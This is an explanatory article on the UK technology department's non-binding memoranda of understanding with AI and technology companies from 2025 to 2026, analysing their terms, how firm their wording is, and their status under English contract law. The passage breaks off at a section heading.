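# UK government memoranda of understanding with frontier AI companies

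## The memoranda, the parties and how they came about

Between February 2025 and June 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran the British government's AI policy, signed a series of memoranda of understanding about artificial intelligence with technology companies. These included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop some of the most capable AI models, and companies that make chips, networks, voices and videos. The memoranda are mostly short and cover AI in public services, research on the security risks of AI, data centres, skills and the sharing of technical information.

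A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. Governments sign them with each other and with companies when they want a public record of a plan without the obligations of a contract. The memoranda covered here are expressly not legally binding. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Cisco on AI opportunities* (2026) is the most explicit example. It has the words "Non-Binding" in its opening line, and neither side can claim damages if the other drops any part of the plan. A department that wants to buy a company's software still has to procure it in the ordinary way, even if there is a memorandum.

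| Date | Company | For the UK | For the company | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2025 | Anthropic | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | Dario Amodei | Public services, AI security research |
| 9 June 2025 | NVIDIA | Feryal Clark, AI minister | Ronnie Vasishta | AI skills |
| 9 June 2025 | NVIDIA | Sir Chris Bryant, telecoms minister | Ronnie Vasishta | University research on telecoms |
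| 16 June 2025 | Cohere | No name published | No name published | Public services, talent, security, defence |
| 21 July 2025 | OpenAI | Peter Kyle | Sam Altman | AI adoption, data centres, technical information |
| 11 December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Liz Kendall, technology secretary | Sir Demis Hassabis | Science, public services, AI security |
| 8 June 2026 | Cisco | Kanishka Narayan, AI minister | Sarah Walker | Digital skills, a pilot in Barnsley |
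| 8 June 2026 | ElevenLabs | Kanishka Narayan | Mateusz Staniszewski | Accessible services, voice research |
| 8 June 2026 | Synthesia | Kanishka Narayan | Victor Riparbelli | Workforce training by AI video |

The dates for Anthropic and NVIDIA are when the memoranda were signed, and the date for Cohere is when its memorandum was published. The date line of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Synthesia on AI opportunities* (2026) mistakenly reads 8 June 2025. Synthesia (2026) announced the agreement on 8 June 2026, at a government summit on AI adoption during London Tech Week.

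Only three of these eight businesses are frontier AI companies, meaning they develop the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google DeepMind, which began as a London start-up, makes Gemini. Cohere, a Canadian company, also trains general-purpose language models, but it sells them mainly to businesses and governments and does not compete to have the top-ranked model. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) focuses on Britain, with sections on defence and research fellowships, but Cohere also signed a similar document with the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*.

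Frontier AI depends on NVIDIA, which designs the chips on which developers train most large models. But one of its two memoranda, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025), is about training people. The other, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025), offers universities tools for research on 6G and other telecoms networks. Cisco makes networking equipment, ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices, and Synthesia makes videos with AI-generated presenters. Officials use the word "frontier" loosely. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) counts ElevenLabs's investment in its British offices as a contribution to the country's status as a hub for "frontier AI".

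The signatories divide in roughly the same way. A cabinet minister signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and junior ministers signed with NVIDIA, Cisco, ElevenLabs and Synthesia. This is weak evidence of how the government ranked its partners, because who signs also depends partly on ministers' availability, but it is consistent with what the memoranda cover. Those with the three frontier companies all provide for exchanges about the abilities and dangers of advanced models, while Cisco's is largely about courses, work placements and hospital appointments in a Yorkshire town.

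The Google DeepMind memorandum is separate from the deal with Google Cloud, Google's business-computing arm, that Kyle announced in July 2025. The UK government's *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy* describes the July deal, under which Google Cloud agreed to help public bodies leave old IT contracts and to aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. The December document, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), devotes far more space to science and security. The two overlap, since DeepMind's engineers also had a part in the July deal, as Global Government Forum's *UK government agrees deal with Google to tackle legacy tech* (2025) reported. The legal party to the December memorandum is Google LLC, and the document includes Google Cloud as DeepMind's partner in a possible version of Gemini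 for government departments.

### The earlier promises on testing

The memoranda continue a practice of voluntary agreement that began under Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from 2022 to 2024. Sunak created DSIT in 2023. BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* summarises the department's remit as driving growth and making Britain a science and technology superpower. On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the chief executives of leading AI companies. In June he said at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. Those three companies' memoranda now matter most, and the phrase "priority access" reappeared in the DeepMind text two and a half years later.

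Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The officials who reviewed the appointment noted in the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had met the company once, at a roundtable, and might have come across it at larger events. They saw no suggestion that he had acted in office with the job in mind.

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute there. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), employs technical researchers who test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also test the safeguards that developers put around the models. AISI was never a regulator. It began with no power to demand a model from a company or stop a release, so its staff could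 examine a model before release only with the developer's permission.

The summit produced a promise meant to fill that gap. On the second day, a group of governments and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed a statement that governments should take part in testing new models both before and after release. The statement did not set a timetable or specify what access testers would get, which affects what they can learn. Testers using the ordinary chat window can see only what the finished product allows, while those given a version without safeguards can find out what the model is able to do. Testers with the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it and study its workings directly, but if the weights leaked, anyone who obtained them would have the company's product.

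Companies kept the promise slowly and unevenly. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers were pressing the institute to explain which tests it meant to run, how long they would take and what would happen if a test found a problem. In April, Politico reported that most of the large developers had still not let the institute test a model before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. The institute's first results, published that May, covered five models already available to the public.

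Pre-release access then improved. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. By December, the British institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before release. The two governments had signed a memorandum that spring to develop such tests together. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented the memorandum as following through on commitments made at the Bletchley summit.

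The voluntary promise had some value, but it included no deadline or defined level of access, so nobody could have shown in April 2024 whether the companies had broken it or were merely late.

### The Action Plan and the first memorandum

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the new government's first big statement on AI was a plan for growth. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Keir Starmer's government published it in January 2025 and agreed to take forward all fifty recommendations. In a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the plan aimed to create one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world.

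The plan recommended that the government do three things. The first was to build up what AI development needs, including trained people, usable public data, and twenty times as much public computing power by 2030. As part of this, the government would designate AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres would get help with planning permission and electricity. The second was to adopt AI in public services by looking for promising tools, piloting them and spreading the ones that worked. The third was to create a new unit, able to form partnerships with private companies, that would secure Britain a stake in frontier AI.

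That last recommendation best explains why a government would want memoranda with Anthropic or OpenAI. Clifford argued that a country which only buys AI from abroad will have little say over it and keep little of the profit. In this context, British ministers talk about sovereign capability, a country's ability to build, run or obtain AI without depending on another state's permission. This is a slightly odd goal to pursue through agreements with American companies. The government's answer was to back national champions and also partner with companies like OpenAI, and its *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* describes up to £500 million of sovereign AI money as meant for both.

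The later memoranda follow the plan closely. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) takes up its infrastructure priorities and mentions the Growth Zones, Cohere's takes up its aims on talent, and the DeepMind, Cisco, ElevenLabs and Synthesia memoranda all cite it by name. The first memorandum, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), was signed a month after the plan came out but does not follow it closely. It uses the plan's word "opportunities" in its title and is otherwise general.

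Kyle and Amodei signed that document on 13 February 2025. The next day, as DSIT published it, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government announced both the document and the new name in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, along with a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (UK government, 2025). He also insisted that the institute's work would not change, in remarks quoted in ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*.

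Announcing the two together made political sense. The government wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and it could present its testing body as a guard against criminals and hostile states, a role the companies had little reason to resent. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* noted that DSIT said at the same time it would seek further agreements with leading AI companies. The NVIDIA, Cohere and OpenAI memoranda followed within six months. Kendall took over from Kyle in September 2025 and signed with DeepMind in December.

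### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, succeeded Starmer on 20 July 2026 (Times Higher Education, *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*, 2026). He broke up DSIT within days. Responsibility for AI strategy, AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's websites and online services, went to the culture department. Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) reports that the government's in-house AI incubator also went to the culture department.

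The department that signed every memorandum in the table therefore no longer exists, and at least three other departments are now responsible for the work it planned in them. The Cabinet Office did not mention the memoranda when it announced the split. Some have years to run. DeepMind's has a term of 36 months and Cisco's has a term of 48.

Kendall left her post in the reshuffle, but Narayan, who had signed the three memoranda of June 2026 as a junior minister, remained in government. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that he became the first AI minister to attend cabinet. His job spans the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. He still held it on 2 December 2026, when he announced awards to British AI companies in the Cabinet Office's *British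 AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that abolishing DSIT would create uncertainty for the businesses and research bodies that had benefited from its dedicated attention. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the institute, was more critical of DSIT's record. Ball quotes his list of the department's faults, which included being beholden to American technology companies and to hype about AI.

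Whether that charge is fair, as far as the memoranda are concerned, depends on the answers to three questions. What does each side give the other in access, money, information or reputation? Does anything in the memoranda, or in the laws and contracts around them, oblige either party to do what it promised? And what do the memoranda show about relations between the British state and the AI industry, above all which depends more on the other?

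## What the published texts say

The memoranda that DSIT signed in 2025 are all under 1,000 words, and Anthropic's is about 400. In documents this short, the wording is good evidence of what each side was willing to state publicly and what both left out, but it is no evidence of how they behaved afterwards. A company could give British officials much more or less access to its models than the wording suggests.

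| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Cohere | Google DeepMind | NVIDIA (two texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore better online access to government information and services | Identify uses across government, possibly in justice, defence and education | Explore tools for civil servants, possibly pilot them | Explore "Gemini for Government"; seek to develop a Gemini for English schools | AI training for public servants, among others |
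| Security research | Continue research with AISI | Possible safety research and safeguards | Possible research with AISI | Joint research with AISI, which gets "priority technical access" | None |
| Infrastructure | Explore "securing the supply chain" | Identify ways to deliver the Action Plan's priorities, possibly in AI Growth Zones | None | Support for automated laboratories | Computing tools for university telecoms research |
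| Information sharing | Anthropic's data on how people use its models | Possible new technical programme | Good practice on AI in defence | Technical exchange on AI's abilities and effects | Research findings, best practice in AI for science |
| Length of term | None given | None given | None given | 36 months | None given |
| What DSIT does alone | Put public needs, privacy and trust first | Nothing | Nothing | Follow the law in future procurement | Bring researchers together with NVIDIA |

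All four AI developers' texts put public services ahead of security research, which fits the government's emphasis on growth, but they differ in how specific they are. The one definite public-service project in DSIT's memorandum with Anthropic is to explore how AI could help people find government information and use services online. OpenAI's has a much wider scope, covering private businesses as well as the state. The joint work may extend to "the UK's hardest problems", but the text names no product and no department other than DSIT. Cohere's lists two teams that might pilot the company's tools, the Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI. DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind is the most concrete. It includes a possible version of Gemini for government departments and another, grounded in England's national curriculum, that DeepMind "will seek to develop".

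Only OpenAI's memorandum has a section on infrastructure. In it, OpenAI agrees to work with DSIT to "identify potential routes" to what the Action Plan calls for, which "may include exploring" a role for OpenAI in the AI Growth Zones. The section does not specify a site, an amount of computing power or a sum of money.

The OpenAI memorandum is the only one of the nine to use the word "sovereign", which appears three times. Its closest thing to a definition is a remark that sovereign AI means Britain continuing to drive critical research and taking an active part in developing the technology. A country could meet that description even if all its public services ran on models rented from abroad.

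NVIDIA's two memoranda are narrower. In DSIT's telecoms memorandum, NVIDIA "intends to" give universities access to AI Aerial, its platform for AI in wireless networks, along with computing infrastructure and simulation tools. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025) lists ten things to explore, from "AI Days" to professional certificates. Both leave resources and timelines to later agreements, and neither mentions AISI.

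The bottom row of the table contains little because DSIT promised very little on its own. In the OpenAI and Cohere texts, the department acts only jointly with the company. In the DeepMind text, it acts alone in one sentence, where it "intends" to conduct future procurement in line with the law, which it would have had to do anyway. The government does contribute AISI researchers' time, though the texts don't specify how much. DSIT's longest list of tasks is in its memorandum with Cisco, where it plans to find suitable universities and colleges, promote Cisco's offerings to academics, help match students to placements and recruit other companies to a work experience scheme.

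### How firm the promises are

A reader can assess each clause by asking who is supposed to act, how firmly the verb commits them, and whether an outsider could tell if they had acted.

"Will" is a weaker word in these memoranda than it looks. British officials have a settled vocabulary for non-binding documents between states, which Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer and consultant to the Foreign Office, set out for a workshop in Vienna in *’Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*. Hill advised drafters to write "will" where a treaty would have "shall", and to express intentions instead of obligations. A memorandum with a company differs from one with a foreign government, but the drafters here seem to have followed the same practice. "Shall" occurs in only two of the nine memoranda, where it sets limits on the partnerships and is never used for the work itself. In DeepMind's it applies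 to the handling of data, and in Cisco's it is in the sentence that rules out damages.

The verb after "will" matters more. "Will provide" means somebody has to hand something over. DeepMind and Google Cloud "will explore" a government version of Gemini, and a couple of meetings would satisfy that.

| Clause | Who acts | Strength | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and DSIT "will continue" research through AISI | Both | Firm, for work already under way | Only from what they publish |
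| OpenAI's work with government "may include" a new information-sharing programme | Both | Weak | Only if one side announced it |
| Cohere's security work "may include exploring" research with AISI | Both | Very weak | Only if research resulted |
| Cohere and the government "will work together to exchange good practice" on defence | Both | Firm, with a vague object | No |
| Cohere "will provide" research fellows with its latest models | Cohere | Firm | Yes, by asking the fellows |
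| DeepMind is to provide AISI with "priority technical access" | DeepMind | Firm, with key terms undefined | Barely |
| British scientists "will receive priority access" to DeepMind's tools | DeepMind | Firm | In part |
| Cisco "plans to provide" at least 60 student placements | Cisco | Moderate | Yes, if Cisco publishes the count |

Anthropic's clause uses a firm verb, but it commits the two sides to continuing work they had already begun. AISI had tested a Claude model before its release in 2024. The clause specifies no amount of work and no topic beyond the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. None of the nine memoranda mentions pre-release testing, although the leading companies had agreed to support it at Bletchley in 2023.

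The memorandum leaves OpenAI's information-sharing programme optional. Under the text, the collaboration "may include" an expansion of OpenAI's partnership with AISI, which would include "the development of" a programme. OpenAI would therefore comply with the text even if nobody ever built one. When announcing the memorandum, OpenAI (2025) openly described its contents as "non-binding commitments to explore". The phrase is less contradictory than it sounds, since Hill recommends "commitments" in place of "obligations".

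Cohere's memorandum has the firmest wording and some of the weakest. DSIT was planning two fellowship schemes, one to teach AI skills to researchers in other fields and one to bring AI researchers to Britain from overseas. Cohere agreed to give the fellows its latest models and expert support. The clause specifies who provides what to whom, so any fellow could report whether the models had arrived. The clause on Cohere's possible research with AISI has none of these details and is hedged twice.

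The defence clause is harder to assess. Its verb is firm, but "good practice" could mean almost anything, and officials and companies seldom discuss military work in public. The exchange might also include "informing the development of policy positions". An outsider could not tell from the text whether a company that sells AI to governments had helped write a government's policy on military AI.

"Priority technical access" is probably the most valuable promise in any of the memoranda, and it is nearly impossible to check. The clause doesn't specify whether AISI has priority over the public, other governments or other outside testers. "Technical" could mean a version of the model without safeguards or just a larger query allowance. The clause also sets no date for access to begin. Ministers have declined to clarify these points. In January 2026, an MP asked whether AISI had seen the latest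 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities, and added that AISI aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The promise to scientists is easier to follow because it lists four tools: AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses; AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms; AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of genetic changes; and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. A UK biologist knows whether she can use AlphaGenome, but to know whether she had priority, she would also need to find out when biologists abroad got it.

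Cisco's memorandum contains most of the numbers, but few of them are firm commitments. Besides the 60 placements for university students over four years, the company "envisions" more than 200 for teenagers on technical courses and "hopes" to reach about 9,000 students through staff volunteering. A further 7,000 work experience places are a shared ambition that depends on other companies joining in. Cisco also aims to train a million people in Britain by 2030, but that total counts from the start of its training academy, so it includes everyone who took a course before the memorandum existed.

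Apart from Cohere's fellowships, the clauses tend to use firm verbs for vague commitments but tentative ones for anything that can be counted. This may just be ordinary caution. If a firm numerical commitment were missed, MPs could hold it against a minister and the company would have to explain the shortfall.

Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* reported that the OpenAI text had no performance measures and that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, found it "very thin on detail". In March 2026 DSIT faced another question, about whether it had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan gave examples of work in progress and referred the questioner to the published texts, but listed no deliverables.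 The question gave DSIT an obvious opportunity to mention a more exact list, if it had one.

### How the drafting changed

The earlier memoranda, with Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI, have almost no general terms. Each ends with a line or two stating that it is voluntary, is not legally binding and does not affect binding agreements or procurement. None has an expiry date, a review date or a procedure for leaving, so a reader cannot tell from the text of Anthropic's whether it is still in use. None has a clause on data or identifies which of the company's legal entities is taking part.

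The OpenAI memorandum has no clause on data, and this led to a dispute in July 2025. Onwurah asked for assurances about which public data OpenAI could use to train its models, and whether the data would stay in Britain. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove pointed out how much the government's data would be worth to OpenAI. DSIT replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets. Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025) records that Narayan repeated this in September and added that the memorandum did not commit the government to any spending. That was a fair reading of the text, but DSIT could have avoided the argument by adding a sentence about data to the memorandum.

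The December memorandum between DSIT and DeepMind has a full section of general terms. It runs for 36 months from the last signature, so it should lapse around December 2028. It creates no financial commitments. The two sides must handle any shared data in line with privacy law, and they may not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. The fuller terms may be a response to the row over OpenAI, or Google's lawyers may have asked for them.

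The data terms do little beyond protecting people's privacy. DeepMind is also to help identify priorities for "AI-ready datasets" in fields such as fusion energy, where experimental measurements are not personal data. In February 2026 a peer asked who would oversee access to those datasets and how the government would document it. Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026) records Baroness Lloyd of Effra's reply for the government that the work was "still in its early phases for many commitments", including the datasets. She did not say who would oversee access to them.

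The terms on conflicts of interest deal with a familiar problem in public procurement. A company that helps a department work out what it needs can steer the department towards its own products and then bid for the contract. That risk exists here because DeepMind "may offer engineering expertise" to departments and to the Incubator for AI, while its sister business would like to sell those departments Gemini. The memorandum states that neither side has any "intent" to do anything that could create such a conflict in a future procurement, and that taking part will neither help nor harm Google's chances in a competition. This is better than not addressing the problem, but a conflict of interest can arise without anyone intending it. The terms do not separate the engineers who advise departments from the staff who sell to them, and they make nobody responsible for checking for conflicts.

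The other new feature is a proper description of the parties as the technology secretary, "acting on behalf of the Crown", and Google LLC of Mountain View, California, which the text calls "Google DeepMind". Every later sentence about what DeepMind will do therefore formally refers to the American company. DeepMind also says it is "committed to supporting the goals" of the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, a technology agreement between the two governments. Those goals, as set out in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, include promoting exports of American and British chips, data centres and models.

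Of the three memoranda DSIT signed in June 2026, only Cisco's resembles DeepMind's, and in some respects it goes further. It runs for 48 months and names a legal entity, Cisco International Ltd. A steering committee that includes Barnsley Council is to review the local work every quarter, and each side appoints a liaison officer. Any sharing of data or technology is to follow standards set in separate binding agreements. The memorandum contains nothing on conflicts of interest, which is a strange gap given that DSIT plans to promote a supplier's products under it.

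The two other June texts, DSIT's memoranda with ElevenLabs and Synthesia, go back to the brief form of early 2025. Neither sets a term, names a legal entity, or includes a clause on data or conflicts of interest. A conflict-of-interest clause would have been useful in Synthesia's case, because the company makes training videos and is to help DSIT shape "future AI skills targets" and decide which groups most need support.

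Much of the wording in the Synthesia and ElevenLabs memoranda is taken from earlier ones. Synthesia's introduction is OpenAI's with the name changed, and its passage on a nationwide pipeline of skills closely follows NVIDIA's. ElevenLabs's aim of improving how citizens use government services online comes from Anthropic's memorandum, and its line on homegrown talent comes from Cohere's. Officials often reuse documents, and there is nothing wrong with that, but it means readers can learn little about a company from the grand phrases in its memorandum. Clauses found in only one memorandum are better evidence of what the two sides discussed.

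The ElevenLabs memorandum describes specific studies that the company and AISI are to carry out. One is on whether people can detect AI-generated voices, and another is on how a voice agent's traits affect the people talking to it. Neither Anthropic's memorandum nor OpenAI's describes a research project that precisely.

### Three meanings of "security"

The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, DeepMind and ElevenLabs all promise or suggest work on security. They use the word for at least three different things, which they treat very unequally.

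The memoranda's passages on risk mostly concern risks from the models themselves, which AISI studies. Anthropic and DSIT are to study "the capabilities and security risks of AI systems" and work to reduce those risks. OpenAI and Cohere may help to develop safeguards. The DeepMind text goes furthest, extending the exchange of information to economic effects and to "indicators of accelerating AI progress", which would presumably give officials some warning if AI began to improve much faster than expected.

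Security can also mean defending the country, and its computer networks in particular. Only DeepMind's memorandum has a clause directly about this. DeepMind will work with the government to "explore AI-enhanced approaches to national cyber resilience", including ways to find and fix threats "at scale". This clause is about using AI for defence, unlike the clauses on AISI's research, which are about dangers from AI itself. Cohere's section on defence and OpenAI's mention of "defence and security" are about the state adopting AI, and neither describes work on protecting networks. Cisco offers courses in cybersecurity, which are training rather than network defence.

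The remaining meaning of "security" is protecting the AI companies against theft and spying. A hostile state that stole a frontier model's weights could run it without the safeguards that AISI had helped to improve. None of the nine memoranda mentions model weights, theft, espionage or staff vetting, although the government calls its testing body the AI Security Institute. The provisions on information sharing are largely about what models can do, and include no plan for British intelligence to warn a company that someone is trying to break in.

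Anthropic's memorandum lists "securing the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure" among the "additional opportunities" that the company and DSIT intend to explore. This could mean protecting chips and software from tampering before they reach a data centre, and perhaps protecting the models that run there. It could equally mean making sure that Britain can buy enough chips. Anthropic's announcement repeats the phrase almost word for word without explaining it. The Tech Prosperity Deal, which DeepMind supports, refers to collaboration on "secure AI infrastructure", which is no clearer.

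The gap has innocent explanations. DSIT was an economic department, and a government helping a company resist foreign spies would have good reason not to publish the details. Other laws may also cover some of what the memorandum leaves out. When an MP asked in October 2025 whether the government would routinely audit the security of OpenAI's data storage in Britain, Narayan's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025), was about the status of data centres as critical national infrastructure and a forthcoming cybersecurity bill, and did not mention the memorandum. Still, AISI's closer access makes the omission more noticeable, because the more DeepMind shows government researchers, the more places its secrets could leak from. The memorandum has rules for personal data but none for keeping models confidential.

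### Announcements and separate memoranda

The publicity around the memoranda is often worded more firmly than the texts. DSIT's web page for the Cisco memorandum describes an agreement that "commits to expand AI training programmes", but in the document Cisco only intends, aims and plans. The UK government's page introducing the OpenAI text, *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), also calls it "an agreement", a word Hill advises officials to avoid in the title of a non-binding document. In OpenAI's announcement, Kyle said the partnership would create well-paid jobs and drive investment in infrastructure. The memorandum gives no investment figure and does not mention jobs.

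Lloyd told the Lords that DeepMind was paying for all of its automated laboratory and that the government had no part in running it, in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). A reader of the memorandum could easily take the laboratory for a joint project, because the text says DeepMind and DSIT will "support the launch of automated R&D and lab facilities" in Britain, and the government had announced the laboratory on the same day as the memorandum, earlier that month.

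In other cases the published text may understate what the two sides arranged. On 11 December 2025, AISI and DeepMind announced a second memorandum, covering research. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and first projects on AI's economic effects and on monitoring chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. DeepMind's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), adds research on models that follow instructions correctly but still harm their users' wellbeing and, more importantly, access to DeepMind's "proprietary models". Both announcements summarise the research memorandum without reproducing its terms. The memorandum may define the access that DSIT's text leaves vague, in which case DeepMind's promise to AISI is stronger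 than the published text suggests.

ElevenLabs has another memorandum with the government. In February 2026, four months before its agreement with DSIT, the company announced a three-year research partnership with the government. It said that under this "new memorandum of understanding" it was giving the government access to its most advanced voice models. That promise is firmer than any in the June text, which also sets no term.

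In March 2026 an MP asked how many of DSIT's AI memoranda were with companies based in Britain. Narayan's reply for the government, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic. It left out the memorandum that ElevenLabs had announced a month earlier, perhaps because he did not count research agreements made through AISI.

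## Whether the memoranda are legally binding

An English court would almost certainly refuse to enforce any of the nine memoranda as a contract, because each one states that it is not legally binding and judges generally give effect to such statements. But these disclaimers only cover what the two signatories owe each other. Officials still have duties to citizens and rival suppliers, and a company that drops its plans may still face other consequences.

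### Contract law

A promise is a contract in English law only if each side gives something in return, the terms are certain enough for a judge to apply, and both sides intended to create legal relations, meaning that they expected the promise to be enforceable in court. The law firm DLA Piper (2022) quotes the Supreme Court's test of intention, which depends on the parties' words and conduct, not their private state of mind. A minister's private belief that OpenAI was bound would therefore not help to show that its memorandum was a contract.

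Judges presume that the parties to a business agreement intend to be legally bound. The leading case on rebutting that presumption is *Rose and Frank Co v JR Crompton and Bros Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in 1924. Rose and Frank distributed Crompton's carbon paper in the United States. In 1913 the companies agreed in writing that their arrangement would bind them in honour only and would not be subject to the courts. Crompton later refused to supply some orders, and Rose and Frank sued. The Lords held that the arrangement was not a contract, because the parties had clearly stated that they did not want one, so neither side could recover damages for a breach of it.

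Rose and Frank did win on the individual orders that Crompton had already accepted, which were binding contracts even though the wider arrangement was not. Similarly, if a department signs a contract for Gemini, both sides have to perform it, whatever the status of the memorandum that led to it.

The title "memorandum of understanding" protects parties from being legally bound much less than an express disclaimer does. Moore Barlow's *Lessons from Sundorne Products v Geminor* describes a 2024 case in which two waste companies signed a memorandum about a joint bid for council work. They did not state that the memorandum was non-binding, and it created binding obligations even though they never concluded the formal agreement they planned. The legal publisher Lexis+ comments on the same case that the heading may influence a court but is not conclusive.

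A memorandum can also be partly binding. In the High Court's *Jean-Daniel Cohen & Ors v RiverRock European Capital Partners LLP & Anor* (2025), three investors had arranged for €3 million to go into a finance business under a memorandum. Every page but the first was marked "subject to contract", which normally means that nobody is bound yet. The deputy judge still ordered repayment with interest, because the memorandum also described itself as legally binding and its repayment terms were complete, setting out who could demand the money, in what circumstances and by when. DSIT's disclaimers make no exception for particular terms. Cohere's promise of models for research fellows is probably definite enough to enforce, but the disclaimer covers it too.

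Most of the other clauses would not be binding even without a disclaimer, because they are promises to explore, identify or discuss. The main authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Walford and others v Miles and another* (1992). Mr and Mrs Miles had agreed in principle to sell their photographic processing business to the Walfords for £2 million, and Mr Miles promised to stop talking to other buyers if the Walfords' bank confirmed their funding. The bank did so, but the couple sold to someone else at the same price. The Walfords argued that the Mileses had been obliged to keep negotiating in good faith. Lord Ackner rejected this, saying that "a bare agreement to negotiate has no legal content". He reasoned that negotiators may walk away at any time and for any reason, and that a judge has no workable way to decide whether a reason was proper.

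A judge would find it just as hard to decide when DeepMind and Google Cloud had explored "Gemini for Government" for long enough. Some lawyers think Lord Ackner was wrong. Mills and Loveridge, in *The Uncertain Future of Walford v. Miles*, call his reasoning faulty and cite later decisions involving mediation. But the courts have kept the rule, and Fenwick Elliott's *Endcape Ltd v Musgrave Generators Ltd* reports a judge applying it as an established principle. Lord Ackner did accept that a promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period can bind, and he did not think a promise to use best endeavours was too uncertain. DSIT's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind contain neither kind of promise.

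Statements of intention have a different weakness because an honest intention can later change. The Court of Appeal dealt with this in a 1989 case about a letter of comfort, which a parent company writes to reassure a bank that is lending to its subsidiary. According to isurv's *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation*, the parent wrote that its policy was to keep the subsidiary able to meet its debts to the bank. The subsidiary defaulted, and the court held that the letter described the parent's policy at the time and promised nothing about the future. In the passage quoted in the case summary *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Malaysia Mining Corporation*, Lord Justice Ralph Gibson wrote that the parent, which had refused to give a guarantee, had accepted "a moral responsibility only". NVIDIA's statement that it "intends to" give universities computing tools could be read the same way.

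Ralph Gibson said that a court would not ignore the meaning of the words just because the parties called their document a comfort letter. DeepMind's clause on "providing AISI with priority technical access" reads more like a promise than a description of policy, so the company's legal protection there depends mainly on the disclaimer.

However, a party can still be liable for lying even if the document is not binding. The Walfords lost their main claim but kept £700 for wasted expenses, because Mr Miles had falsely said he would stop dealing with other buyers. A department might have a similar claim if a company signed a memorandum without intending to do what it described, but the department would have to prove both the falsehood and a resulting loss.

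### Legitimate expectation

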